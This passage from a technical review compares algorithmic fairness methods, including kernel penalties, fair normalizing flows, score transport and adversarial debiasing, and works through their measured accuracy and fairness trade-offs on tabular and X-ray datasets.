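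MMD compares groups, which is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) handles such attributes with one kernel for the scores and another for the attribute. For every pair of people, it computes the similarity of their scores and the similarity of their attributes. It centers each similarity by subtracting the two people's average similarities and adding back the overall average, then multiplies the two centered values and averages the products over all pairs. The result is positive if people of similar age tend to have similar scores. With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the scores and the attribute are independent. For two groups coded 0 and 1, with the product of the codes as the attribute kernel, HSIC equals MMD times the squared product of the groups' population shares. In the eight-person example, that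 is about 0.03 × 1/16, or 0.002.

Either penalty can target equalized odds if the developer computes it separately for each outcome. Both penalties constrain only distributions. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) notes that individual representations can still differ after MMD matches the groups.

Jiang and colleagues added a penalty to logistic regression for the Wasserstein-1 distance between each group's score distribution and a common distribution. One version of their method uses the attribute only in training. Developers can also combine a penalty with adversarial training. In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) train a treatment-recommendation model against an adversary and also penalize the covariance between the attribute and the model's output, because adversarial training alone can be unstable. With two groups, zero covariance guarantees only that the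 groups' average outputs are equal, so adversarial training must still remove any other differences between the groups' outputs.

### Fair normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network with a special structure that lets a developer calculate exactly how it changes probability densities. For example, a flow that doubles every input spreads the same people over twice the range and so halves the density. If a flow *f* turns an input *x* with density *p*(*x*) into *z*, then

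log density of *z* = log *p*(*x*) + log |det(∂*x*/∂*z*)|,

where the last term accounts for the stretching.

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) train a separate flow for each group so that both groups' representations have nearly the same distribution. If incomes average $40,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other but have the same shape, the flows could subtract $40,000 and $30,000. Anyone who knows the group can reverse the calculation, so the only information the representation loses is which flow produced it. The drawback is that choosing the right flow requires knowing the person's group.

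Since the developer can compute both densities at every *z*, they also know the optimal adversary, which guesses the group with the higher density. No other adversary can exceed its accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. Δ is unsuitable for gradient descent, so training minimizes the prediction loss together with a smooth substitute for Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups taken in both directions.

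For categorical data, no training is necessary. Balunović and colleagues proved that sorting each group's possible inputs by how common they are, then matching them in order, gives the smallest possible Δ. This can destroy the information a lender needs. In the home-ownership example, owners make up 80 percent of Group 1 and renters 80 percent of Group 2, so the rule matches Group 1's owners with Group 2's renters, and Group 1's renters with Group 2's owners. Δ is then zero, but 80 of the 160 people in the first pair repay and 20 of the 40 in the second, so both pairs have a repayment rate of 50 percent. To limit such losses, Balunović and colleagues also create a second matching, which pairs inputs with the same predicted outcome, and choose at random between the two. The probability of choosing each matching sets the balance between accuracy and fairness.

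The ceiling holds for the densities the developer supplies, which are usually estimates. If each estimate is within *ε*/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true Δ is at most *ε* higher than the calculated one. But *ε* is usually unknown, and densities are hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, such as images. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) rightly calls known densities a significant assumption. Still, Parikh and colleagues chose these flows for their 2026 experiments on tabular data because most well-known methods had failed to remove the attribute.

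### Moving the scores after training

Score transport leaves the trained model unchanged and moves each group's scores onto the Wasserstein barycenter, using the rank-by-rank weighted average described earlier.

For the eight people, the groups are equally large, so the new score is the plain average:

| Rank within group | Group 1 score | Group 2 score | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
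| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 0.7, one person from Group 1 and nobody from Group 2 qualified for approval under the original scores. Under the new scores, one person from each group qualifies, and the groups' approval rates are equal at every other threshold too.

To score a new applicant, the lender estimates their rank by interpolation. An original score of 0.5 lies halfway between 0.4 and 0.6 in Group 1, so the new score lies halfway between 0.35 and 0.6, at 0.475. In Group 2, the same 0.5 lies two thirds of the way from 0.3 to 0.6 and becomes about 0.517. The method gives two people with the same original score different new scores because of their group, so the lender must know each applicant's sensitive attribute to use it.

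Jiang and colleagues looked for the common distribution that changes the fewest decisions when the threshold is random, rather than the one that minimizes the squared error. With two groups of different sizes, their criterion leaves the larger group's scores unchanged and moves only the smaller group's. If Group 1 made up three quarters of the population in this example, their criterion would change 2.2 percent of decisions on average, compared with 3.3 percent under the weighted average, but all of its changes would affect the smaller group.

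A developer who wants only partial independence can mix the original and new scores. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues showed that giving the new score a weight of *λ* reduces the average demographic parity gap by a fraction *λ*. A weight of 0.5 would reduce the gap here from 8.75 to 4.375 percentage points.

The guarantee for transport does not depend on convexity, convergence or an adversary. It is limited mainly by sample size, because the lender has to estimate ranks from past applicants. If the past applicants' scores have no ties and new applicants come from the same population, 1,000 past applicants from a group are enough to keep that group's approval rate within about 4 percentage points of the target at every threshold, with 95 percent confidence.

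### Choosing a method

If a developer needs one independent score and may use the attribute at prediction time, transport is the natural first choice because it has the strongest guarantee and requires no retraining. If the attribute is unavailable at prediction time, as Zhao and colleagues assume, an adversary or a penalty can still work, but the developer has to check the resulting scores on new data. If several tasks will use the same representation, the developer needs a method that acts on the representation itself.

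| Method | What it makes independent | Attribute needed at prediction time? | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Score | No, but the predictor may use it | Independence if an optimal adversary gains nothing from the score |
| Adversary on the representation | Representation | No, but the model may use it | A limit on every later classifier's parity gap, if the adversary is optimal |
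| MMD or HSIC penalty | Score or representation | No, but the model may use it | Independence if the penalty is zero, with a suitable kernel and unlimited data |
| Fair normalizing flows | Representation | Yes | A ceiling on any adversary's accuracy, if the density estimates are right |
| Score transport | Score | Yes | Independence up to sampling error, with a lottery for tied scores |

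## How has adversarial debiasing done on tabular data?

Early experiments on the Adult census data suggested that adversarial debiasing could remove much of the difference between predictions for men and women while lowering accuracy by only one or two percentage points. In larger comparisons since 2023, however, the results of adversarial training varied widely, and simpler penalties closed the gap more reliably.

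### The 2018 result on Adult

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000, with and without an adversary. The adversary also received each person's true income class, so the aim was equalized odds rather than demographic parity. On 16,281 test records, accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 percent with the adversary, and the error rates for men and women were nearly equal.

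The loss fell unevenly. The published counts of correct and incorrect predictions give these rates:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Predicted to have a high income | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

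Women made up a third of the test records but accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors. Training equalized the error rates mostly by making the better rate worse. The false positive rate for women, which had been lower than men's, more than doubled, while men's higher true positive rate fell by almost seven percentage points. The debiased model predicted a high income for 195 more women than before, but it correctly identified only two more women as high earners.

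The demographic parity gap fell from 17.2 to 10.0 points. With base rates of 30.0 percent for men and 10.9 percent for women, equalized odds itself requires a gap of about nine points, so the remaining gap isn't a failure of the method. The experiment is therefore good evidence about equalized odds, but weak evidence about how much accuracy a classifier loses when its score is made independent of sex.

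Zhang and colleagues reported that the remaining differences in error rates were not statistically significant. But the test data included only 590 women with high incomes, so the results are also compatible with a gap of about five percentage points in true positive rates.

The repair that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 is a useful comparison because it needs no retraining. Using only the unconstrained model's yes-or-no predictions, it would switch about 9 percent of men's positive predictions to negative and 6 percent of women's negative predictions to positive, chosen at random. Both error rates would then match exactly between men and women, and accuracy would be 83.6 percent, almost a percentage point lower than with adversarial training. A repair that could also move the thresholds would change borderline decisions instead of random ones and might have closed that gap, but calculating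 its accuracy would require the individual scores.

Adversarial training can narrow the gap it targets while widening another. An earlier model by Alex Beutel and colleagues aimed only for equal true positive rates. According to Zhang and colleagues, it narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates on Adult from 12 to 7 points but widened the gap in false positive rates from 7 to 15.

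### Turning up the adversary's weight

Zhao and Gordon tested demographic parity directly. Their predictor was a neural network with three hidden layers, and their adversary was trained to predict each person's sex from the 100 features in the last hidden layer. They varied only the weight on the adversary's loss. The separate error rates below are calculated from the sums and differences they reported.

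| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 0.1 had no visible effect. A weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and added 0.9 percentage points to the error rate, the best result for adversarial training in the studies discussed here. The error rate again rose more for women than for men.

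Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and closed only 0.4 points of the gap. The move toward parity cannot explain a loss that large. A developer could have closed the same 0.4 points by taking the network with a weight of 5 and switching randomly chosen negative predictions to positive for 0.4 percent of all women. Women were 32.7 percent of the sample, so even if every switched prediction had been wrong, the overall error rate would have risen by only 0.13 points.

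One possible explanation is that such a heavy weight left the prediction loss with little effect on training. Another is that the network removed information about sex that the parity gap does not measure. The adversary took 100 internal features as input, while the gap is based on decisions at a single threshold. Zhao and Gordon did not report how well a new model could predict sex from those features, so their results can't separate the two explanations. They also gave only one figure for each weight, without showing how much results vary between training runs.

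### How much accuracy is there to lose on Adult?

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult dataset, predicting a low income for everyone would satisfy parity exactly and have an error rate of 24.6 percent. No sensible method can do worse than that, so requiring parity can raise the error rate by at most 8.9 points, from 15.7 to 24.6 percent.

On that scale, the network with a weight of 5 lost a tenth of the unconstrained network's gain over the trivial model, and the network with a weight of 50 lost half. Zhang and colleagues' model lost 1.5 points, about 16 percent of its advantage. A drop of "only" two or three points on Adult is therefore larger than it sounds, since three points is roughly a third of the model's gain over the trivial model.

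### Comparisons with simpler penalties

Results from separate papers are hard to compare. Accuracies on the Adult dataset in five well-known fairness papers differed by up to 17 points, partly because the researchers prepared and split the data differently. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) documented this in *FFB*, which introduced the Fair Fairness Benchmark. They put the main training methods into one code base and ran 45,079 experiments on census, credit, re-arrest, face and text data.

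The benchmark included adversarial debiasing and several alternatives that add a penalty to the prediction loss. One penalizes the difference between the groups' average scores. Another, the prejudice remover, penalizes the mutual information between prediction and attribute, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A third uses HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, as its penalty. Han and colleagues trained each method with many weights on the penalty or adversary and plotted accuracy against the parity gap, both relative to an unconstrained model.

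Han and colleagues found adversarial debiasing hard to control. With the other methods, a larger fairness weight generally reduced the fairness gap, but adversarial debiasing did not respond as reliably, and its results showed no consistent relationship between accuracy and fairness. This is a practical problem because the weight is the main control a developer has. HSIC gave the best overall balance between accuracy and fairness, and did particularly well on tabular data.

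The gap averaged over all thresholds, which is the more relevant measure for score independence, showed the same pattern. On Adult, the unconstrained model's average gap was 18.4 points, compared with 16.7 points at the usual threshold.

Other methods can be unstable too. On tabular data, Han and colleagues found that fairness measures fluctuated more than accuracy during training for the methods they studied. Some data sets, such as German Credit, are also too noisy to support firm conclusions. The unconstrained model's gap between men and women on German Credit averaged 7.4 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A method with no effect could appear to halve that gap by chance, and Han and colleagues advise against using the data set to evaluate fairness methods.

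Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a starker failure in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. They trained neural networks on Adult and repeated their main experiments on ten random splits of the data. The table shows the averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 85.6 ± 0.3% | 0.908 | 16.5 ± 0.9 points | 8.4 ± 3.2 points |
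| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3% | 0.831 | 16.3 ± 7.5 points | 14.2 ± 8.6 points |
| Penalty on average scores | 82.4 ± 0.4% | 0.869 | 1.3 ± 1.0 points | 20.2 ± 1.1 points |
| HSIC penalty | 82.9 ± 0.2% | 0.873 | 2.7 ± 0.5 points | 18.5 ± 1.2 points |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5% | 0.908 | 2.1 ± 0.9 points | 2.4 ± 1.2 points |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by four points and, on average, did not change the parity gap. The simplest penalty reached a gap of 1.3 points with higher accuracy than adversarial training. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75 percent accurate on this data, so adversarial training lost almost 40 percent of the unconstrained model's advantage over that baseline, while the simple penalty lost about 31 percent.

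Equalizing average scores with the penalties increased the difference in true positive rates from 8.4 to 20.2 points, an example of the conflict between parity and equalized odds.

The last row is Liu and colleagues' own method. It uses the same three kernel averages as the MMD penalty but takes their logarithms:

log(average within Group 1) + log(average within Group 2) − 2 × log(average between the groups)

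For the eight people in the earlier MMD example, this comes to about 0.05. Taking logarithms makes the penalty depend on the ratio of the averages, so rescaling all the similarities does not change it.

Kernel penalties evidently need careful tuning too, and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty may not work reliably. Liu and colleagues tested it with different kernel widths, which set how close two scores must be to count as similar. For a width of 1, one of their tables reports an accuracy of 84.7 percent and a gap of 5.6 points. Another reports 24.8 percent and 3.4 points for what appears to be the same configuration. A model would get 24.8 percent accuracy by predicting a high income for everyone. With a width of 10, which they recommend, the gap was 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty.

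### Comparisons with separate thresholds

A developer who is allowed to use the sensitive attribute when making decisions can instead train for accuracy alone and then choose a threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this approach in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, a study of 11,000 models. Their main experiments targeted equalized odds on five prediction tasks from recent US census surveys, the largest of which had 2.3 million records.

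Earlier comparisons of fairness methods had two problems. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could do better because its model produced better scores to begin with. They also compared a method that only approximately equalized error rates with thresholds that equalized them exactly, which made the thresholds seem to sacrifice more accuracy than necessary.

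"Unprocessing" tests whether a fair model's accuracy comes from better scores. It takes the model's scores and chooses new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose a fairness method produces a model with 82 percent accuracy and a small difference in error rates between groups, while a plain model with repaired thresholds is 81 percent accurate. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy to 84 percent, and the plain model reached only 83 percent before its repair, the fair model had better scores to begin with. One can then apply ordinary threshold repair to both sets of scores and compare the two models at the same level of disparity.

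Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each census task, using 50 randomly chosen settings for each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method. They then took the model that was most accurate before postprocessing and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of disparity, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within statistical error. The result held with four racial groups and with two.

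On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method rather than a plain model. This suggests that fairness training can occasionally improve the scores themselves, although Cruz and Hardt note that some fairness methods use much more computation, which could explain part of the advantage.

None of the 20 combinations included an adversarial method, so the study is not direct evidence that thresholds beat adversarial debiasing. The most similar method in the study was the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, which reached low disparity only by losing a lot of accuracy. For demographic parity, Menon and Williamson's result also favors separate thresholds, so an adversarially trained model could beat them only by producing better scores. Where the law forbids using the attribute in decisions, the comparison with HSIC and other penalties matters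 more.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) used demographic parity to compare FairBayes, which trains for accuracy and then sets group thresholds, with three methods that account for fairness during training. The study plotted each method's accuracy against its parity gap at a range of settings and measured the area the resulting curve covered. A larger area means better combinations of accuracy and fairness.

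On Adult, FairBayes covered 0.785, and the three training methods covered 0.755, 0.724 and 0.649. On the Broward County re-arrest data, two of the training methods covered more (0.841 and 0.819) than FairBayes (0.760). But these figures are averages of only five runs, and the standard deviations on the re-arrest data ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 for the four methods, so that ranking could easily change. On a second measure, FairBayes produced fewer poor combinations than all three training methods on both data sets.

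The study's own method combines the two approaches by training the model so that borderline scores cluster near the thresholds that parity requires, then adjusting the thresholds. It reached 0.801 on Adult and 0.816 on the re-arrest data. On Adult, its gain over adjusting thresholds alone is well within the variation between runs. None of the methods in this comparison used an adversary either.

### Would better tuning rescue it?

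Adversarial debiasing may have been poorly tuned in these comparisons. Liu and colleagues tried ten values between 0.5 and 3.5 for the adversary's weight, compared with 15 values between 0.000001 and 150 for their own method. Zhao and Gordon got their best result with a weight of 5, above the range Liu and colleagues tried for the adversary. The weights in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the networks and training procedures differed, but Liu and colleagues' search was clearly narrow.

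The failure looks at least partly due to unstable training, not just a narrow search over the adversary's weight. If the weight had merely been too small, accuracy and the gap should have stayed close to the unconstrained model's, as they did when Zhao and Gordon used a weight of 0.1. Instead, accuracy fell by four points and the gap varied enormously. Han and colleagues also varied the adversary's weight and found no setting that worked reliably.

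The variation between runs affects how we should read the early successes. If the gaps in Liu and colleagues' adversarial runs were normally distributed with a mean of 16.3 points and a standard deviation of 7.5, the smallest of ten would average about 5 points. A researcher who published only the best run could report a large improvement from a method that achieves none on average. There is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues or Zhao and Gordon did this, and the steady fall in the gap as the weight rose from 0.1 to 5 is hard to attribute to chance, but neither paper reported repeated runs.

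The unconstrained model's gap varied by less than a point between splits, so most of the spread in the adversarial results probably reflects real differences between the trained models rather than sampling error. A developer could therefore partly overcome the instability with more computation, by training ten models, measuring each on validation data and keeping the best one. The selected model would still need testing on data not used to select it, and it might not be accurate enough to be worth keeping.

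Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), who favor the method, acknowledged in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that finding a good fixed weight takes extensive manual tuning. They proposed an algorithm that adjusts the weight automatically after each pass through the data. It divides the lower group approval rate by the higher one and compares the ratio with a target. If the target is 0.9 and the ratio is 0.6, the shortfall is a third of the target, so the weight rises by a third of a preset step. If the ratio exceeds the target, the weight falls. The weight stays between 0.1 and 1.

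Researchers have also replaced ordinary neural networks with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn smooth curves where ordinary networks use fixed functions. They reported better results than existing methods on two sets of applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, with 4,442 and 26,243 records.

The weight adjustment addresses a real difficulty because it responds to the measured approval rates, which are what the developer cares about. The theoretical argument for stability is less convincing. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague proved that the network's output changes smoothly when a person's data change. But training changes the network's weights, and the convergence theorem for adversarial debiasing requires the adversary's loss to be convex in the adversary's weights, which smoothness in the inputs does not ensure. The published algorithm also trains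 the adversary before each block of predictor updates and keeps it fixed during the block, so the predictor could learn to fool that adversary while a newly trained one would still predict the sensitive attribute.

### Does the choice of adversary matter?

"Adversarial debiasing" covers several algorithms, and the comparisons have not tested all of them. Han and colleagues used gradient reversal because they considered it more stable, so they did not test Zhang and colleagues' projection step. In Liu and colleagues' search, the adversary's weight did not grow during training. Without that increase, Zhang and colleagues' models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, the intended criterion.

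The benchmark partly supports the view that design matters. Its second adversarial method, by Madras and colleagues, applies the adversary to a representation and also trains the model to reconstruct the original data. Han and colleagues found that this method's fairness measures were steadier during training than those of any other method, so training against an adversary is not always erratic. HSIC still balanced accuracy and fairness better.

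The adversary that worked for Zhang and colleagues had only five adjustable parameters and took the score and the true outcome as inputs. One parameter controlled how sharply it distinguished scores above 0.5 from scores below, so it could in effect use only the yes-or-no decision. Such an adversary is well suited to equalizing error rates at one threshold but can miss differences at others, and the published results cover only the decisions at 0.5.

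### Authors and their rivals

Most of these comparisons come from people with a method to promote. Authors usually spend more effort on their own method than on the alternatives, as with the unequal search ranges in Liu and colleagues' study. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of thresholds, also co-invented threshold repair, but he and Cruz reduced this problem by searching extensively over the settings of competing methods and releasing their code and detailed results.

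Any bias Liu and colleagues had toward their own method cannot explain all of their results. Two competing methods, the penalty on average scores and the HSIC penalty, brought the parity gap below three points with higher accuracy than adversarial training. Adversarial debiasing did clearly worse than the penalty on average scores, and that comparison is the fairest in the study because the penalty's search range, 0.5 to 4, was almost the same as the adversary's.

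Han and colleagues had less at stake because they did not invent HSIC. One co-author, Han Zhao, had also run the Adult sweep with Geoffrey Gordon and developed adversarial methods himself, so they had no obvious reason to make such methods look bad. But they showed the scatter of the adversarial results mainly in plots that combine several data sets, which makes it hard to say how large the failure was on any one of them. Liu and colleagues give numbers for Adult, but the two studies used the same number of records and features and a similar stopping rule, so they may share flaws in their setup. A stronger test would run the original algorithm, with its projection step and changing weight, many times on several data sets and give every rival method an equal search budget.

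## What happens when independence is nearly achieved?

Many published estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making scores independent of a sensitive attribute come from models that never became independent. If training fails to remove the attribute, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show how much would be lost by removing it. Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows to get much closer to independence, then measured how much information about the attribute remained and how much predictive performance fell. On five tabular tasks, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.19. On two X-ray tasks it fell by only 0.01, but the models' representations kept more information about patients' sex.

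### The experiments

The study appeared in September 2026 with entirely new experiments, replacing an earlier version, *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023). It compares unconstrained models with models trained for representation invariance ("invariant" below) and for class-conditional invariance.

To study large differences in base rates, Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, in both the training and test data. In the X-ray data, that group was women.

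| Task | Outcome | Groups | Natural base rates | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women / men | 11% / 31% | 6% / 31% |
| Dutch census | High-level occupation | Women / men | 33% / 62% | 20% / 62% |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime above the median | Communities with smaller / larger Black populations | 26% / 69% | 15% / 69% |
| Taiwan credit | Default next month | Women / men | 21% / 25% | 12% / 25% |
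| COMPAS (Broward County) | Re-arrest within two years | White / Black defendants | 39% / 54% | 24% / 54% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lungs | Women / men | 34.0% / 30.9% | 20.5% / 30.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | Women / men | 15.7% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 16.0% |

The natural rates for women in the last two rows were calculated by reversing the deletion. They show that the X-ray tasks had almost no gap in base rates until the researchers created one.

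The tabular experiments also covered natural base rates, equal base rates and the deletion of three quarters of the positive cases. They totalled 1,800 runs, with seven strengths of the invariance constraint, two density estimators, two sets of inputs and three random seeds. Another 60 runs used the X-rays. The researchers then trained probes, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on held-out representations to predict a person's group, and recorded the highest AUROC among them.

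### How much prediction suffered

The table gives the results after deletion, at the strongest setting of the constraint.

| Task | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, invariant | AUROC, class-conditional | Probe AUROC, unconstrained | Probe AUROC, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
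| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The invariant tabular models lost between a quarter and a half of the unconstrained models' advantage over guessing. Using different inputs or a different density estimator barely changed this.

The artificial base rates are not the main reason for the loss, since the invariant model's AUROC was also 0.71 on the Dutch census with its natural base rates. Balunović and colleagues, who invented the method, also found large losses on some unaltered data. On Communities and Crime, accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent when they reduced the total variation distance between the groups' representations from 1 to 0.23. The loss was much smaller on a set of health records, where accuracy fell 3.9 points as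 the demographic parity gap fell from 39 to 8 points.

Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error explains little of the loss, although Parikh and colleagues attribute the loss to it. Given the base rates in the natural Dutch data, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.29 under parity, but the invariant model's error rates summed to 0.70.

Much of the AUROC loss on the Dutch data comes from making the whole representation invariant. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores, AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the invariant representation, and the parity gap was just as small. Score independence therefore accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.19 loss. If the alignment preserved the order of people within each group, as score transport does, that 0.08 comes entirely from changes in how men and women rank relative to each other.

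The remaining 0.11 probably comes from how the flows match people. At full strength, the categorical version matches combinations of inputs only by how common they are in each group. A combination that usually goes with a senior job among men can therefore share a representation with one that rarely does among women. The tabular results are thus a reasonable measure of how much accuracy this method loses, but they overstate the loss needed to make a score independent.

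Class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. Parikh and colleagues conclude that unconstrained models encode more about group membership than they need for prediction, so developers can remove some of it with almost no loss of performance. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the per-seed results in the appendix do not average to the headline figures for the class-conditional tabular models. On Taiwan credit, for example, the per-seed AUROCs range from 0.70 to 0.72, but the reported average is 0.75. The per-seed list may describe a different configuration, since other tables in the appendix agree with the headline figures. The invariant models' results are consistent throughout.

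### Did error rates become less equal?

Parikh and colleagues write that invariance degrades equalized odds because the two are incompatible. Their table supports this on only four of the seven tasks. The table lists the demographic parity gap and the equalized-odds gap, which measures how far the groups' true and false positive rates differ. Both gaps are in percentage points here.

| Task | Parity gap: unconstrained | Invariant | Class-conditional | Equalized-odds gap: unconstrained | Invariant | Class-conditional |
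|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 | 4 | 17 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 30 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 43 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 21 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Edema | 15 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 13 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The incompatibility theorem rules out an equalized-odds gap of zero for these invariant models, but it does not imply that the gap must grow. Whether it grows depends on how large the unconstrained model's gap is.

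On edema, the class-conditional model came close to equalized odds with a parity gap of 5 points. The unconstrained model's parity gap was 15 points, so a developer who gradually strengthens invariance first moves toward equalized odds and then past it. The runs with weaker constraints follow this path:

| Edema model | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
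| Unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.978 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| Invariance weight 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.693 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Invariance weight 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Invariance weight 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

The equalized-odds gap for cardiomegaly follows the same pattern, falling from 9.2 points at the start to 1.0 at the middle weight, then rising to 5.1 at the highest. A hospital that cares about equal error rates would do better to use the middle weight.

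On the Dutch census, the unconstrained model had a parity gap of 30 points but already nearly satisfied equalized odds. Reducing that gap to 1 point could only make error rates less equal.

Adult does not fit this account. Its unconstrained parity gap was 40 points, far above the class-conditional model's 17, yet the equalized-odds gap still rose, probably because the invariant score became almost useless for women. Parikh and colleagues measured the slope of the outcome's log-odds against the log-odds given by the score. A slope of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that differences in score carry no information. Among women on Adult, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06. A score that separates high from low earners among men but not among women cannot have equal error rates for both groups.

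The results also depend on the decision threshold. The main table uses the threshold that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, invariance raised the equalized-odds gap on the Dutch census from 6 to 22 points but lowered it on the other four tabular tasks. Some of those reductions mean little. On Adult, the gap dropped from 39 to 6 points, but the invariant model was only 78 percent accurate, about what predicting a low income for everyone would achieve. Parikh and colleagues point out this problem for Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS. They also say that their finding on Communities and Crime holds at both thresholds, but at 0.5 the gap there fell from 27 to 19 points.

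### Calibration got worse everywhere

The evidence on calibration is more consistent. An invariant score has the same average in both groups, so its average errors must differ between the groups by exactly the gap in base rates.

In the Adult dataset after deletion, the base rates for men and women were 25 points apart. The invariant model overestimated women's chance of a high income by 11.6 points on average and underestimated men's by 11.2. On the Dutch census, the errors were 22.4 points for women and 21.9 for men. On edema, the model overestimated women's risk by 6.9 points and underestimated men's by 3.2. In a hospital, these errors mean more unnecessary follow-up for women and more missed disease among men.

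The difference between the groups in positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, also rose on all seven tasks. On the Dutch census, it rose from 27 to 63 percentage points. The study's text mentions the increase for only four of the five tabular data sets, but its table also shows one for the fifth, COMPAS, from 23 to 33 points.

Invariance causes only part of the miscalibration. The unconstrained Dutch model already had a 22-point difference between its average errors for men and women, compared with 2 points for the unconstrained Adult model. The deletion of half of the women in senior jobs probably explains the larger Dutch difference. It makes sex predictive, and a model that does not receive sex can adjust for this only if it can infer sex from other inputs. Adult includes a column that distinguishes husbands from wives, and probes recovered sex from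 the unconstrained Adult model with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for the Dutch model.

Class-conditional invariance also made calibration worse, but usually by less than full invariance did. On the Adult dataset, the difference in average errors was 15 points, compared with 23 under full invariance.

### Why did the X-ray models lose so little?

One possible explanation is that the X-ray models never became invariant. Probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, and the probe results for edema barely improved between the middle and highest weights. The early fall in probe AUROC from 0.98 to 0.69 may not be due to the invariance objective. In a separate experiment, Parikh and colleagues compressed the representation without an invariance objective, and probe AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.80.

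That experiment covered 51 configurations of many methods on edema at its natural base rates, with a single training seed. The unconstrained model had a task AUROC of 0.840 and a probe AUROC of 0.961.

| Approach | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| HSIC penalty | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Obliviator, a concept-erasure method | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
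| Altering only the score, without using sex | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 |
| Altering only the score, using sex | 0.836–0.837 | 0.513–0.517 |

Making gender almost impossible to predict from the representation beyond chance lowered performance by 0.02 to 0.09, even though men and women had similar base rates. If the goal is an invariant representation, the headline loss seems to be small partly because gender information was not fully removed.

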